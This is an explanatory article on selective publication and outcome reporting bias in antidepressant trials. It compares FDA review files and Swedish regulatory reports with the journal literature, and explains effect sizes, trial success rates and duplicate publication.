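# FDA review files compared with the published literature on antidepressant trials

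## How drug trials reach the FDA and how they reach journals

Before a company may sell an antidepressant in the United States, it has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. The evidence comes from clinical trials, most of which the company designs and pays for. It must send the results to the FDA. It can also write them up for a medical journal, where doctors read them, but for decades companies were free to decide which trials to publish and how to present them.

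Turner, Matthews and colleagues later obtained the FDA's files and matched them, trial by trial, to the journal articles. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), they found that 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

### What an antidepressant trial measures

Trial 317 tested desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant that the FDA approved in February 2008 under the brand name Pristiq. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial had 350 patients with major depression, of whom 110 were on desvenlafaxine, 125 on a placebo and 115 on venlafaxine, an older antidepressant. Patients were randomly assigned to a treatment, and neither they nor their doctors knew which one.

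A placebo is a dummy pill that looks like the drug. Many depressed people improve over a couple of months whichever pill they take, so if patients on the drug improve by ten points and patients on placebo by eight, the drug's estimated effect is two points. The venlafaxine group helps test whether the trial could detect an antidepressant's effect. If venlafaxine, an established drug, doesn't beat placebo either, perhaps it couldn't.

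Antidepressant trials usually measure improvement in points on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. A clinician interviews the patient and scores symptoms such as low mood, guilt and insomnia. The common version covers 17 symptoms, and the worst possible total is about 50. A patient who starts at 24 and finishes at 14 has improved by ten points.

Two groups of patients will almost never improve by exactly the same amount, even if everyone takes dummy pills. The P value is the probability of a difference between the groups at least as large as the one in the trial if the drug did nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant when P is below 0.05, so a result with P = 0.03 is significant but one with P = 0.37 is not.

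Significance depends heavily on how many patients took part, which is why researchers also calculate an effect size. The usual one here is Hedges's g, the difference between the drug and placebo means divided by their pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores among patients). If the drug beats placebo by 2.4 points and the standard deviation is 8, g is 0.3. By the usual benchmarks 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. FDA reviews and journal articles often leave out the means or the spread, so in 2008 Turner and colleagues used an equivalent formula:

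g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo)

Here t is the test statistic used to calculate the P value, and the n's are the group sizes. With groups of 110 and 125 patients, as in trial 317, a result only just reaches significance when g is about 0.26. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of several trials into one average that gives larger trials more weight. A trial of 300 patients with g = 0.2 and a trial of 100 with g = 0.6 average roughly 0.3, rather than the 0.4 that equal weighting would give.

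Trial results also depend on how the analysis treats patients who drop out. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whereas a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the treatment plan. If 100 people start the drug and 30 stop because of nausea or because they feel no better, the intention-to-treat analysis covers all 100, and the per-protocol analysis covers only the remaining 70, who will probably look healthier. Including the dropouts requires filling in their missing scores. One method carries each person's last score forward to the end of the trial. Another, the mixed model, estimates the missing scores from the pattern of everyone's visits. The two methods can give different results for the same patients.

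Researchers can measure and analyse a trial's outcomes in many ways, and choosing among them after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. If a trial of a useless drug measures five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is statistically significant is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single outcome. The safeguard is to write down one primary outcome, and the method for analysing it, in the protocol before the trial starts.

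### The route to the FDA

A company that wants to use a US trial to support a drug's approval has to register the trial with the FDA before running it. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed psychiatric drugs at the agency, explained this requirement in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (2004). The company registers by submitting an investigational new drug application, which contains the first trial's protocol, and submits protocols for later trials as amendments.

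When the trials are over, the company files a new drug application, which must include the raw data and the results analyzed by the methods in the protocol. A physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and other FDA staff then write long assessments, which together make up the FDA review. The statisticians often rerun the company's analysis from the raw data, using the method in the protocol. The reviewers' superiors add shorter memos, and the FDA then decides whether to approve the drug for the proposed use.

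Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, argued that FDA review is arguably stricter than peer review at a journal, in response to a suggestion by an editor at *PLoS Medicine* that company data of this kind had not had independent review. FDA reviewers can check the original protocol to see whether the company has switched its hypothesis after the fact. Journal reviewers typically have neither the protocol nor the raw data, only the summary statistics that the authors chose to give them. Turner is a former FDA reviewer defending FDA reviews, but the argument rests on what each group of reviewers can see, and it seems right about that. FDA review is still not an independent experiment, because the company ran the trial and collected the data.

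Trial 317 did badly on this route. Desvenlafaxine failed to beat placebo significantly on the primary outcome, and the FDA judged the trial negative.

### The route to a journal

Journals can publish only the manuscripts they receive. The sponsor and the authors decide whether to write up a trial, which results to put first, and whether to combine it with other trials. The editors then decide whether to accept the manuscript.

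Trial 317 appeared only in an article that pooled it with trial 309, a European trial of the same drug. The FDA had judged both trials negative. The article reported a statistically significant benefit in the abstract and again at the start of the results section, but did not give the non-significant results of the individual trials until the fifth page of that section.

Merging two trials makes it easier to reach significance because there are more patients, but that wasn't enough here. When Turner and colleagues combined the primary results of the two trials as the FDA had reported them, they got g = 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28, P = 0.27). The published result reached significance because the article used a mixed model to handle dropouts, whereas the primary analysis had carried their last scores forward.

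This didn't require inventing any data, and a mixed model is a respectable method. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the methods a company agrees on with the FDA aren't necessarily better than the alternatives. But a reader of the article can't tell how many other analyses the company could have presented instead.

In outcome reporting bias, a trial is published, but its results determine which outcomes or analyses the article includes. In study publication bias, the whole trial goes unpublished. Study 367, for example, tested two doses of extended-release venlafaxine (Effexor XR) against placebo, yielding P values of 0.37 and 0.14. Turner (2013), in *How to access and process FDA drug approval packages for use in research*, describes finding the trial in the FDA review but not in any journal. Spin is a matter of wording. An article may accurately report that the drug missed its primary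 outcome, then conclude that the drug is effective because patients slept better.

Review articles can repeat overstated trial results. According to one review of controlled-release paroxetine for panic disorder, the drug had "demonstrated efficacy in three well designed studies". Turner looked up the three studies in the FDA's statistical review. One was strongly positive. The second had P = 0.38 on the primary analysis and reached significance (P = 0.039) only on a secondary one. The third was negative on both.

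*Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) suggests that studies with negative results go unpublished more because investigators don't submit them than because editors reject them. In a follow-up of studies that US ethics boards had approved, journals had rejected only 6 of the 124 that remained unpublished. Among 745 manuscripts submitted to the medical journal JAMA, positive and negative studies had similar chances of publication. Investigators who hadn't submitted their work mostly cited negative results or a lack of interest or time. These findings aren't specific to antidepressants, and the 2008 comparison couldn't establish whether companies had held back its missing trials or journals had rejected them.

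### Why the FDA's list is nearly complete

The FDA's files are so useful because the agency learns that a trial exists before anyone knows how it will turn out, so a company can't quietly drop the failures from the list. The medical review should contain a table of all the trials on the drug, and Turner recommends treating that table as a registry and checking each trial for a matching article.

The FDA's list of trials is much better than the journals' list, but it is still incomplete. The files cover trials meant to support approval or a label change in the US. They leave out most trials funded by other government agencies or foundations, many that individual investigators run with company money, and foreign trials of drugs that nobody tried to sell in the US. The FDA also generally doesn't release its files on rejected drugs. *Discrepancies between FDA documents and ClinicalTrials.gov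 for Orphan Drug-related clinical trial data* reports that some medical reviews had no table of studies, and that the table for the cancer drug Brukinsa omitted a pivotal trial (one of the trials that provide the main evidence of efficacy). McGauran and colleagues also mention evidence that companies have submitted trials selectively to regulators.

The FDA posts many of its reviews of drugs approved since 1997 on a website called Drugs@FDA. For older drugs, outsiders have to file a freedom of information request, and the wait can be long. The 2008 team found the reviews of four newer drugs online and got paper copies for the other eight from colleagues who had already requested them.

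Even the online files take time to navigate. For Effexor XR, the statistical review is 98 pages long, and the medical review comes in two parts of 86 and 98 pages. The first part's table of contents lists a table of studies on page 110, which is in the second part. Many files are scanned images, so readers can't search them without first running text recognition.

The FDA's website often has the review only for a drug's first approved use. Effexor XR's review for depression is online, but in 2013 people still had to request its review for generalised anxiety. OpenTrials, a project to make trial data easier to find, automatically downloaded everything on the site and listed the approved uses that had no review attached. The FDA's responses to requests can also be incomplete. McGauran and colleagues report that when the psychologist Irving Kirsch and co-workers asked for data on six antidepressants,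 the FDA did not disclose relevant data from 9 of 47 trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

Outsiders receive the FDA staff's account of the trials. The agency doesn't release data on individual patients, so nobody outside it can repeat its reanalysis.

### Two positive trials, and any number of negative ones

For most of this history, the FDA expected two positive trials before it would approve a drug. Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials at the time, give the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. A single trial of a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of producing a significant result in the drug's favour (half of the usual 5%, since the other half are flukes in favour of placebo). The chance of two such results in two trials is about 6 in 10,000.

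That calculation assumes that the company runs exactly two trials, but it could run more. Vilazodone, which the FDA approved in January 2011, had two positive trials and five negative ones. A useless drug has about a 120 in 10,000 chance of getting two positive results by fluke in seven trials, some twenty times its chance in two trials. That chance is still low, and it's no reason to think that vilazodone is useless, but requiring two positive trials gave weaker protection against a fluke than it would have if the company had run only two.

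The FDA tolerates failed trials because drugs that work often fail trials. Suppose a drug's true effect is g = 0.3. A trial with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo, about the median total for the older antidepressants, would reach significance only about 45% of the time. If the FDA had required every trial to succeed, a company running two trials of that size would fail to win approval for this drug about 80% of the time. Turner and colleagues also note that one non-significant trial doesn't show that a drug is ineffective.

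I think the more important consequence is for everyone downstream of the approval.

The FDA either approves a drug or doesn't, and two successful trials can be enough for approval even if five others failed. A doctor choosing between treatments needs to know how large the benefit is, and the five failed trials matter as much as the two successful ones for estimating that.

The two-trial expectation has since loosened. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals most often rested on one study. Prasad and Makary declared one trial the default in a February 2026 article, and a revised draft guidance followed in June. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* notes that neither official is still in post, and in July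 RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reported a retreat from policies Makary had announced in journal articles. The new default therefore looks unsettled. If it lasts, future FDA files may contain fewer trials to compare with the journals.

### Why the journals can't reveal their own gaps

FDA files are slow to obtain, and statisticians have devised tests that need only the published articles. The best known is the funnel plot, which charts each trial's effect size against its precision. Precision depends mostly on the number of participants. Results vary more among small trials than among large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel around the average. If small trials with poor results are missing, one of the funnel's bottom corners will be empty.

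Funnel plots can mislead in several ways. Small trials may differ from large ones for reasons unrelated to publication bias, such as sicker patients or higher doses, and this also makes the plot lopsided. When there are only a few trials, chance alone can create a gap or hide one. The method also works best when the missing trials are small, but the unpublished trials of older antidepressants were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients respectively. Outcome reporting bias is even harder to spot, because the trial still appears on the plot but with a more favorable result. Turner and colleagues concluded that none of the available tests was known to detect bias reliably or to rule it out.

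## The comparison of 74 FDA-registered trials, 2008

Funnel plots would not have revealed that antidepressant trials were missing from the published literature. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes a funnel plot of the published trials for each of 12 drugs, and none looks lopsided, although 23 of the 74 trials on the FDA's list were missing. Turner and colleagues had identified those 23 in 2008 by starting from the FDA's list and then looking for the articles.

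Robert Rosenthal, a co-author of the study, coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979 for researchers' habit of publishing positive results and filing the rest away. In his worst case, which the American Medical Association (2009) recounts, journals contain only the 5% of trials that came out positive by chance, while the other 95% go unpublished. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer pointed out in Slate in 2008 that researchers had been analysing the FDA's data on the same trials since the late 1990s, mostly to argue about the placebo effect. In 2003, a Swedish team matched 42 trials with their publications. Turner and colleagues did the matching for 12 drugs on the US market and calculated how much selective publication had inflated the apparent benefit of each.

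### Matching trials to articles

The FDA had approved the 12 drugs between 1987 and 2004. For each drug, Turner and colleagues took every randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of short-term treatment for depression from the FDA reviews. That gave them 74 trials with 12,564 adult patients. They used data only on doses that the FDA later approved, so that groups given doses too low to work wouldn't lower a drug's average.

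The researchers sorted the trials by the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome. They called 12 trials questionable rather than positive or negative. Some of these missed significance on the primary outcome but reached it on several secondary ones. Others were "failed" trials, in which even an established antidepressant didn't beat placebo. If a trial tested several doses and only some of them worked, the researchers used the FDA's overall decision.

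The researchers then searched PubMed, the reference lists of review articles and the Cochrane register of controlled trials for articles on the trials. If they found nothing, they phoned or emailed the drug company's medical information department. If that failed too, they sent the department a certified letter asking whether the results had been published anywhere, with a deadline for a written answer. They counted a trial as unpublished only after all these steps had failed. To check that an article described the right trial, they compared the drug, the doses, the number of patients, any comparison drug, the length of the trial and the name of the principal investigator. They excluded articles that covered more than one trial, a choice that Eli Lilly later criticized. When a trial had two or more articles of its own, they used the earliest.

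Deciding what each article presented as its main result was harder, because few articles named a primary outcome. The team therefore used the first comparison between drug and placebo in the text of the results section, or in the first table or figure that the text cited, and called this the "apparent primary outcome". The rule is crude but mechanical, so the team couldn't apply it more harshly to articles they disliked, and the result it selects is probably close to what a busy doctor would take away.

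### Where the 74 trials ended up

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Almost all the positive trials were published. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and 3 were published as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. The 95% confidence intervals, 84% to 99% for the journals and 39% to 63% for the FDA, do not overlap.

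The proportions are similar when counting patients instead of trials. The 23 unpublished trials had enrolled 3,449 people, and another 1,843 were in trials whose articles contradicted the FDA's verdict. Together they made up 42% of all patients. Each of the 12 drugs had at least one trial that was either unpublished or published as positive despite the FDA's verdict.

Some of the study's results are widely misquoted. Turner and colleagues calculated that positive trials were about 12 times as likely as the others to be published in a way that agreed with the FDA (37 of 38, against 3 of 36). The American Medical Association's summary describes this as 12 times the chance of being published at all. The ratio for publication of any kind is about 2.5, because 14 of the 36 non-positive trials were also published, most of them as if they were positive. *Antidepressant Studies Unpublished* (Carey,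 2008), a New York Times report, gave publication rates of 94% for positive trials and 14% for the rest. The correct rates are 97% and 39%.

The pattern of selective publication doesn't depend on grouping the questionable trials with the negative ones. Of the 24 trials that the FDA considered clearly negative, only 3 were published as negative, and Turner and colleagues found that the link between a trial's result and its publication remained significant when they left the questionable trials out. A sceptic could still object to the grouping, because 6 of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA described questionable trials, and an optimistic reading isn't absurd when several secondary outcomes are significant.

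A different rule for identifying an article's main result could have changed the team's verdict on two articles at most. Of the 11 conflicting articles, 9 omitted the non-significant result on the protocol's primary outcome. The other 2 reported it but gave more prominence to a more favourable result.

### How much of the inflation came from missing trials

To compare the journals with the FDA, the team needed an effect size for every trial from both sources, which they could calculate from a P value and the group sizes. For example, in a trial with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo, P = 0.03 corresponds to t = 2.19, and the formula g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo) gives g = 0.36. They made t negative if the drug did worse than placebo. Some reports gave only "P < 0.05" or "not significant", so the team had to fill in a value by a set procedure, and some of the effect sizes for single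 trials are therefore approximate.

They then averaged the trials in three ways:

- All 74 trials, using the FDA's figures, gave g = 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.35).
- The 51 published trials alone, still using the FDA's figures, gave 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41).
- The same 51 trials, using the figures in the journal articles, gave 0.41 (0.36 to 0.45).

The journal articles therefore inflated the apparent benefit by 0.10, or 32%. Turner and colleagues didn't divide that total by cause, but the averages allow an estimate. Dropping the unpublished trials raises the FDA average from 0.31 to 0.37, so study publication bias accounts for about 0.06. Replacing the FDA's results for the remaining trials with the published ones raises the average to 0.41. That further 0.04 comes from how the articles reported their results, and recovering the missing trials would not have corrected it. The averages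 are rounded, but roughly three-fifths of the inflation seems to come from missing trials and two-fifths from altered reporting.

The FDA-based average has some independent support. Kirsch and colleagues used FDA data on four of the 12 drugs and found an effect size of 0.32, as Turner and Rosenthal noted in *Efficacy of antidepressants* (2008).

The split varied a lot from drug to drug:

| Drug (US brand name) | All trials, FDA figures | Published trials, FDA figures | Published trials, journal figures | Total increase |
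|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone (Serzone) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Mirtazapine (Remeron) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Bupropion SR (Wellbutrin SR) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Paroxetine (Paxil) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Duloxetine (Cymbalta) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Venlafaxine (Effexor) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Venlafaxine XR (Effexor XR) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 27% |
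| Citalopram (Celexa) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Escitalopram (Lexapro) | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Fluoxetine (Prozac) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Paroxetine CR (Paxil CR) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% |
| All 12 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 32% |

(Turner and colleagues worked out the percentages before rounding, so they don't always match the other columns exactly.)

For bupropion SR, all of the inflation came from missing trials. The one published trial had 230 patients and a favourable result, and its article matched the FDA's figures, but unfavourable trials with 627 patients were not published. All of the fluoxetine trials were published. According to Kramer, the only problem the team found with them was a 1986 article that presented an inconclusive result from a 42-patient trial as positive. Although three-fifths of the sertraline trials were unpublished, most of that drug's inflation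 came from the way articles reported the rest.

The table covers few trials per drug and is a poor guide to which antidepressant works best. Paroxetine ranks highest, but Turner (2009), in *Understanding Antidepressant Research*, warned against reading much into that. The difference between paroxetine and most of the other drugs wasn't statistically significant, and paroxetine's maker may simply have been better at running trials.

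For every drug, the journals' figure was higher than the FDA's, but the FDA's figure still showed a benefit over placebo. Even the unpublished trials favoured the drugs slightly, with an average g of 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22). Turner said that the drug did at least numerically better than placebo in almost every trial, but not always by enough to reach significance. Whether an average benefit of 0.31 is large enough to matter to patients is a separate dispute.

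### Why about half of the trials should have failed

Effective drugs often fail in trials this small, and the averages above let us estimate how often. The calculation below uses only Turner and colleagues' formula and averages, but they didn't publish it.

In a trial of about the typical size, with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo, the square root in the formula is 0.163. To reach P = 0.05, t has to be about 1.98, and 1.98 × 0.163 gives g = 0.32. So the trial succeeds only if the drug beats placebo by at least 0.32 standard deviations among the patients who enrolled.

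If the true effect is 0.31, the average across the FDA's files, trial results will scatter around that value. Slightly more than half will fall below the 0.32 needed for success, so about 47% of trials should succeed. The FDA counted 51% as successes. Its record looks very much like that of modestly effective drugs tested in trials too small to detect the benefit reliably.

The journals' record is not believable in the same way. At a success rate of 47%, the chance of getting 48 or more positive results in 51 trials is less than one in a trillion. That rate assumes the FDA's effect size, which is in dispute, but the journals' record is also implausible under their own effect size. If the true effect were 0.41, about 70% of trials this size should succeed, and 48 or more successes out of 51 would happen only about once in 40,000 tries. A normal success rate of 94% would require a true effect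 of about 0.58, which only paroxetine reached, even in the journals.

The trials varied in size. The published ones averaged 179 patients, and using that number raises the expected success rate to about 78% for a true effect of 0.41, still well below 94%. A careful reader could therefore have worked out from the journals alone that something was wrong with them, but would have needed the FDA's files to identify the missing trials or to tell missing trials apart from altered ones.

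Turner and colleagues warned that inflated effect sizes lead researchers to enrol too few patients. A researcher who relies on the journals' effect size of 0.41 and wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result will plan for about 94 patients per group. If the true effect is 0.31, that trial has only about a 56% chance, and would need about 164 patients per group to reach 80%. The inflated estimate therefore makes another failed trial more likely, and that trial might also go unpublished.

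### Trials that had appeared in pooled articles

The drug companies disputed the findings within days. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Lilly lashes out at clinical data suppression suggestion* (2008) quotes Lilly's reply that two Cymbalta trials on the unpublished list had appeared in journals twice, in 2002 and 2003. Lilly had also presented them at conferences and posted the results on its website in 2004. The company added, correctly, that the study listed no Prozac trials as unpublished.

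Both Cymbalta trials had appeared in articles covering more than one trial, which the team's rules excluded. Turner and colleagues had conceded in the paper that they had probably counted as unpublished some trials that were "technically" published. They also noted that bundling negative trials with positive ones tends to accompany publishing the same data more than once.

Lilly's correction changes the totals only slightly. Removing Lilly's two trials from the unpublished list shortens it from 23 to 21. Even if both had counted as openly published negative trials, the share of positive results in the journals would have dropped only from 94% to about 91%. Other companies may also have published pooled articles, so the true correction could be somewhat larger.

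It matters more whether a reader of a pooled article can tell how each trial turned out. Lilly didn't address that in the passages that Outsourcing-Pharma quoted. In 2022, Turner and colleagues were willing to accept a pooled article as transparent if it highlighted the non-significant results of the individual trials. That seems a better rule than excluding pooled articles altogether. The reporting of desvenlafaxine trials 309 and 317 didn't meet it.

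Lilly argued that the team's way of counting might suit an academic discussion but was the wrong way to judge whether a company had been open about its data. *Study focuses on publication bias in journals* (Landers, 2008) reports that Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, likewise said it shared its results through abstracts and presentations as well as articles. These arguments have some merit, since results on a company website aren't secret. But Turner and colleagues were asking what doctors would learn from the medical literature, and a doctor who looked up Cymbalta in the journals would have seen an effect size of 0.40, compared with 0.30 in the FDA's files.

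### Whether the FDA's analysis was the right one

Turner and colleagues conceded that the analysis companies agreed on with the FDA isn't always the best available, so some of the 11 conflicting articles may have used better statistics. They defended the FDA's verdict as the standard on the grounds that the companies had chosen the analysis in advance.

If authors had switched methods purely on scientific grounds, a few of the trials the FDA judged positive should have turned negative in print. None of the 37 published ones did, while 11 trials the FDA had not judged positive were published as positive. A more sensitive method would help a drug that works, so an even split would not be expected, but it is hard to explain by better statistics alone why all 11 changes favored the drug.

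The FDA's figures may also be too favourable. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, points out that registering a trial doesn't correct biases in its design, and that companies still have some choice over which patients to exclude and how to handle borderline measurements. These trials usually carry forward the last scores of patients who drop out, which can also exaggerate a drug's benefit.

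Turner and colleagues studied only drugs that won approval, which may also have inflated the effect estimates. Ioannidis illustrated this with a simulation in which a drug with a true effect of 0.20 goes through five small trials in each of 40 countries. A country approves the drug only if its own five trials average at least 0.20. About half of the countries approve it, and their trials show a clearly inflated effect, although nobody has hidden or altered anything.

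Ioannidis thought these problems had more likely raised the FDA-based estimates than lowered them, but stressed that the exact bias was uncertain. If he was right, the true effect size is below 0.31, and the journals overstated it by more than the 2008 comparison indicates.

### Whether the missing trials deserved publication

Kramer objected that companies hurrying a drug to market sometimes enrol people who are barely depressed, or use doses that are too low. Barely depressed people tend to get better on placebo, which hides the drug's effect. Journals then don't get these trials, or don't want them, because the results aren't credible. On this view, the published trials are the better ones, and their average may be closer to the truth than the average of all 74. In Psychiatric News' *Published Clinical-Trial Data Give Incomplete Picture*, John March, a psychiatrist at Duke University,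 similarly blamed high placebo response in badly run industry trials. He said that publicly funded trials had shown a clearer difference between drug and placebo.

Ninan, Poole and Stiles used a version of this argument in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, to defend leaving a negative trial of low-dose venlafaxine unpublished. According to the American Medical Association's account, they said the trial had helped to establish how the drug's effect depends on the dose. They implied that this was useful to regulators but merited no more than a supporting role in another article.

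Turner and colleagues had anticipated the objection that some trials were too flawed to publish. The companies had plenty of money and staff, and had written their protocols to international guidelines. Turner and colleagues argued that a company with such a trial owed the patients a convincing public explanation, because they had taken risks to participate.

That is more an ethical reply than a statistical one, and it leaves open whether the missing trials really were worse. There are several reasons to doubt that poor quality explains much of the pattern:

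- The team had already excluded doses that the FDA didn't go on to approve, which removes part of the low-dose problem.
- Quality would have to track results almost perfectly. The same companies ran the positive trials, and all but one of those were good enough to publish.
- Eleven of the 36 non-positive trials also turned out to be good enough to publish, once the articles led with a favourable result.

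The low average of the unpublished trials isn't evidence of poor quality. If all 74 trials had been equally good, with 75 patients per group and a true effect of 0.31, the ones that missed significance would still have averaged about 0.19, because a trial misses significance when its result happens to be low. The actual average for the unpublished trials was 0.15, with a confidence interval that includes 0.19, so chance alone could explain it, although some of these trials may have been worse than the others.

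The American Medical Association's article suggests how an honest researcher could come to blame a negative result on a trial's practical shortcomings. Every trial has such shortcomings, but people overlook them when the result is positive.

### Who kept the trials out of the journals

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell who was responsible for the missing trials, but Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told Carey that patients take a risk to be in a trial "and then the drug company hides the data". Alan Goldhammer of the industry's trade association replied that all the data came from before 2004 and that companies had since become more open, a claim later tested against trials of newer antidepressants.

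Editors also had reasons to prefer positive results. In 2004 the editors of 12 leading medical journals admitted that inconclusive trials interest them less, because such trials don't change what doctors do. Donald Klein, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Carey that journals and study authors, as well as companies, may drop underwhelming trials. In KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*, Drazen defended the *New England Journal*, saying it had been making a conscious effort since 2002 to publish more negative trials, and that a third of the trials it published in 2003 were negative. Of the 51 antidepressant articles, 3 were negative. But half of the 12 drugs had won approval by August 1996, well before that effort began, so the 2003 figure is weak evidence of how journals had treated their trials.

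Later research on medical studies in general suggests that authors and sponsors are mostly responsible for non-publication. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, gathered 54 surveys that had asked investigators why their work was never published. In the median survey, 85% of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal, and the lowest figure was 55%. Investigators reported this themselves, but the figure is probably not too high, because blaming an editor would have been more comfortable. It agrees with the US follow-up that McGauran and colleagues described, in which journals had rejected very few of the unpublished studies.

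The science journalist Sharon Begley reached the same conclusion in *antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*. Begley argued that there are so many journals that almost anything can get published somewhere, and an article in an obscure journal would still have counted as published. Rejection by a few editors therefore doesn't explain why a trial never appeared anywhere.

Journals may still be partly responsible, because investigators who expect editors to reject a paper may not write it.

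Failure to submit a trial for publication does not always mean suppression. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, a study of many kinds of drugs, found no specific case of a sponsor forbidding investigators to publish. One investigator thought the data well worth publishing and had tried several times, but the company and the lead researcher never had time for it at once. Still, companies seem to have found time to publish nearly all of their positive antidepressant trials. Assigning staff to the positive trials first can leave the same gaps in the literature as deliberately withholding the negative ones.

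Thomas Laughren, who ran the FDA's psychiatry division, told Carey that the agency had long known that favourable trials were more likely to be published and had been "struggling with" this for years. Laughren did not object to full access to trial data, but wondered how to fit it all into the leaflet that comes with a drug.

There is much less doubt about who was responsible for the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA. Journals accepted all of them, so rejection played no part. The companies had given the FDA the results on the primary outcome, but nine of the articles left those results out. An editor could have asked for the protocol and compared it with the manuscript, but only the sponsors and their authors could have known what was missing without asking.

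## The Swedish comparison of 42 SSRI trials, 2003

A journal editor would have needed the trial protocols to catch the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA. Five years before the 2008 study, Melander, Ahlqvist-Rastad and two colleagues at the Swedish drug regulator compared journal articles with trial protocols and the companies' full trial reports. Their paper, *Evidence b(i)ased medicine* (2003), covered five selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac and Zoloft. Sweden had approved all five for major depression between 1989 and 1994.

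A company applying for approval in Sweden had to submit a full report of every trial it had run, plus any information it had about trials run by others. For the five drugs, the files contained 42 placebo-controlled trials of the approved doses, each lasting four to eight weeks. The team searched three databases and the reference lists of reviews, and asked the companies whether anything was missing. They found 38 articles published from 1983 to 1999. These happened to contain data from 38 of the trials, but the articles and trials did not match one to one.

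The team compared the two sources by response rate, the percentage of patients who improved by a set amount. In most trials, their score on the Hamilton scale had to fall by at least half. Four trials based their response rates on other scales.

### One trial, several articles

*Different patterns of duplicate publication* (von Elm, Poglia and colleagues, 2004) defines duplicate publication as publishing an article that overlaps substantially with one published elsewhere. Half of the Swedish trials (21 of 42) contributed to at least two articles, and three of them contributed to five.

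The amount of duplication varied among the drugs, which the team identified only by number. Drug 3 had no duplication. For drug 1, two sets of trials each appeared in three pooled articles with different author lists and slightly different results, and none of these articles cited the others on the same set.

Eight trials of drug 2 produced three pooled articles. Two were published at the same time, one covering two of the trials and the other all eight. They had one author in common, but neither mentioned the other. The third reanalysed five of the eight trials, and its authors didn't disclose that they had left out the other three. The pooled article on drug 4 didn't identify its trials. Two of them later appeared in stand-alone articles by entirely different authors, so a reader would have taken them for new evidence.

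Duplicate publication can distort a meta-analysis. *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues, 1997) found nine trials of ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery, spread over 23 reports. With each trial counted once, doctors would have to treat 6.4 patients with the most duplicated dose to prevent vomiting in one of them. Counting the duplicates as separate trials lowered that figure to 4.9, which overstated the benefit by 23%.

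This happened because the trials with the best results appeared repeatedly. Counting a trial twice changes the average only if its result differs from the others, but it always makes the average look more precise than it is.

To test for the same problem, the Swedish team calculated each drug's published response rates once without any duplicates and once including the duplicates that an outsider probably couldn't have recognised. The results were nearly the same, perhaps because many of the duplicates were pooled articles that mixed strong and weak trials.

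Publishing several articles from one trial can also be reasonable. In *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 191 trials from leading journals, 46% of which had led to further papers, 475 in all within five years. They accept such papers if each answers a distinct question and names the original trial. Most of the pooled SSRI articles did not name the original trials.

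### Where the non-significant trials went

Exactly half of the 42 trials had found the drug significantly better than placebo on the primary outcome.

| Result on the primary outcome | Trials | Article of its own | Pooled article only | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 21 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Not significant | 21 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 42 | 25 | 13 | 4 |

(The pooled-only figures follow by subtraction from the ones that Melander and colleagues give.)

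Trials with significant results were about three times as likely as the others to get an article of their own. In five earlier studies of publication bias, which covered research with more varied funding, the ratio was 2.3. Melander and colleagues suggest that the ratio was higher for the SSRI trials because the sponsors probably decided alone whether to publish. Companies had initiated all of these trials, and the investigators were mostly practising doctors for whom research was a sideline.

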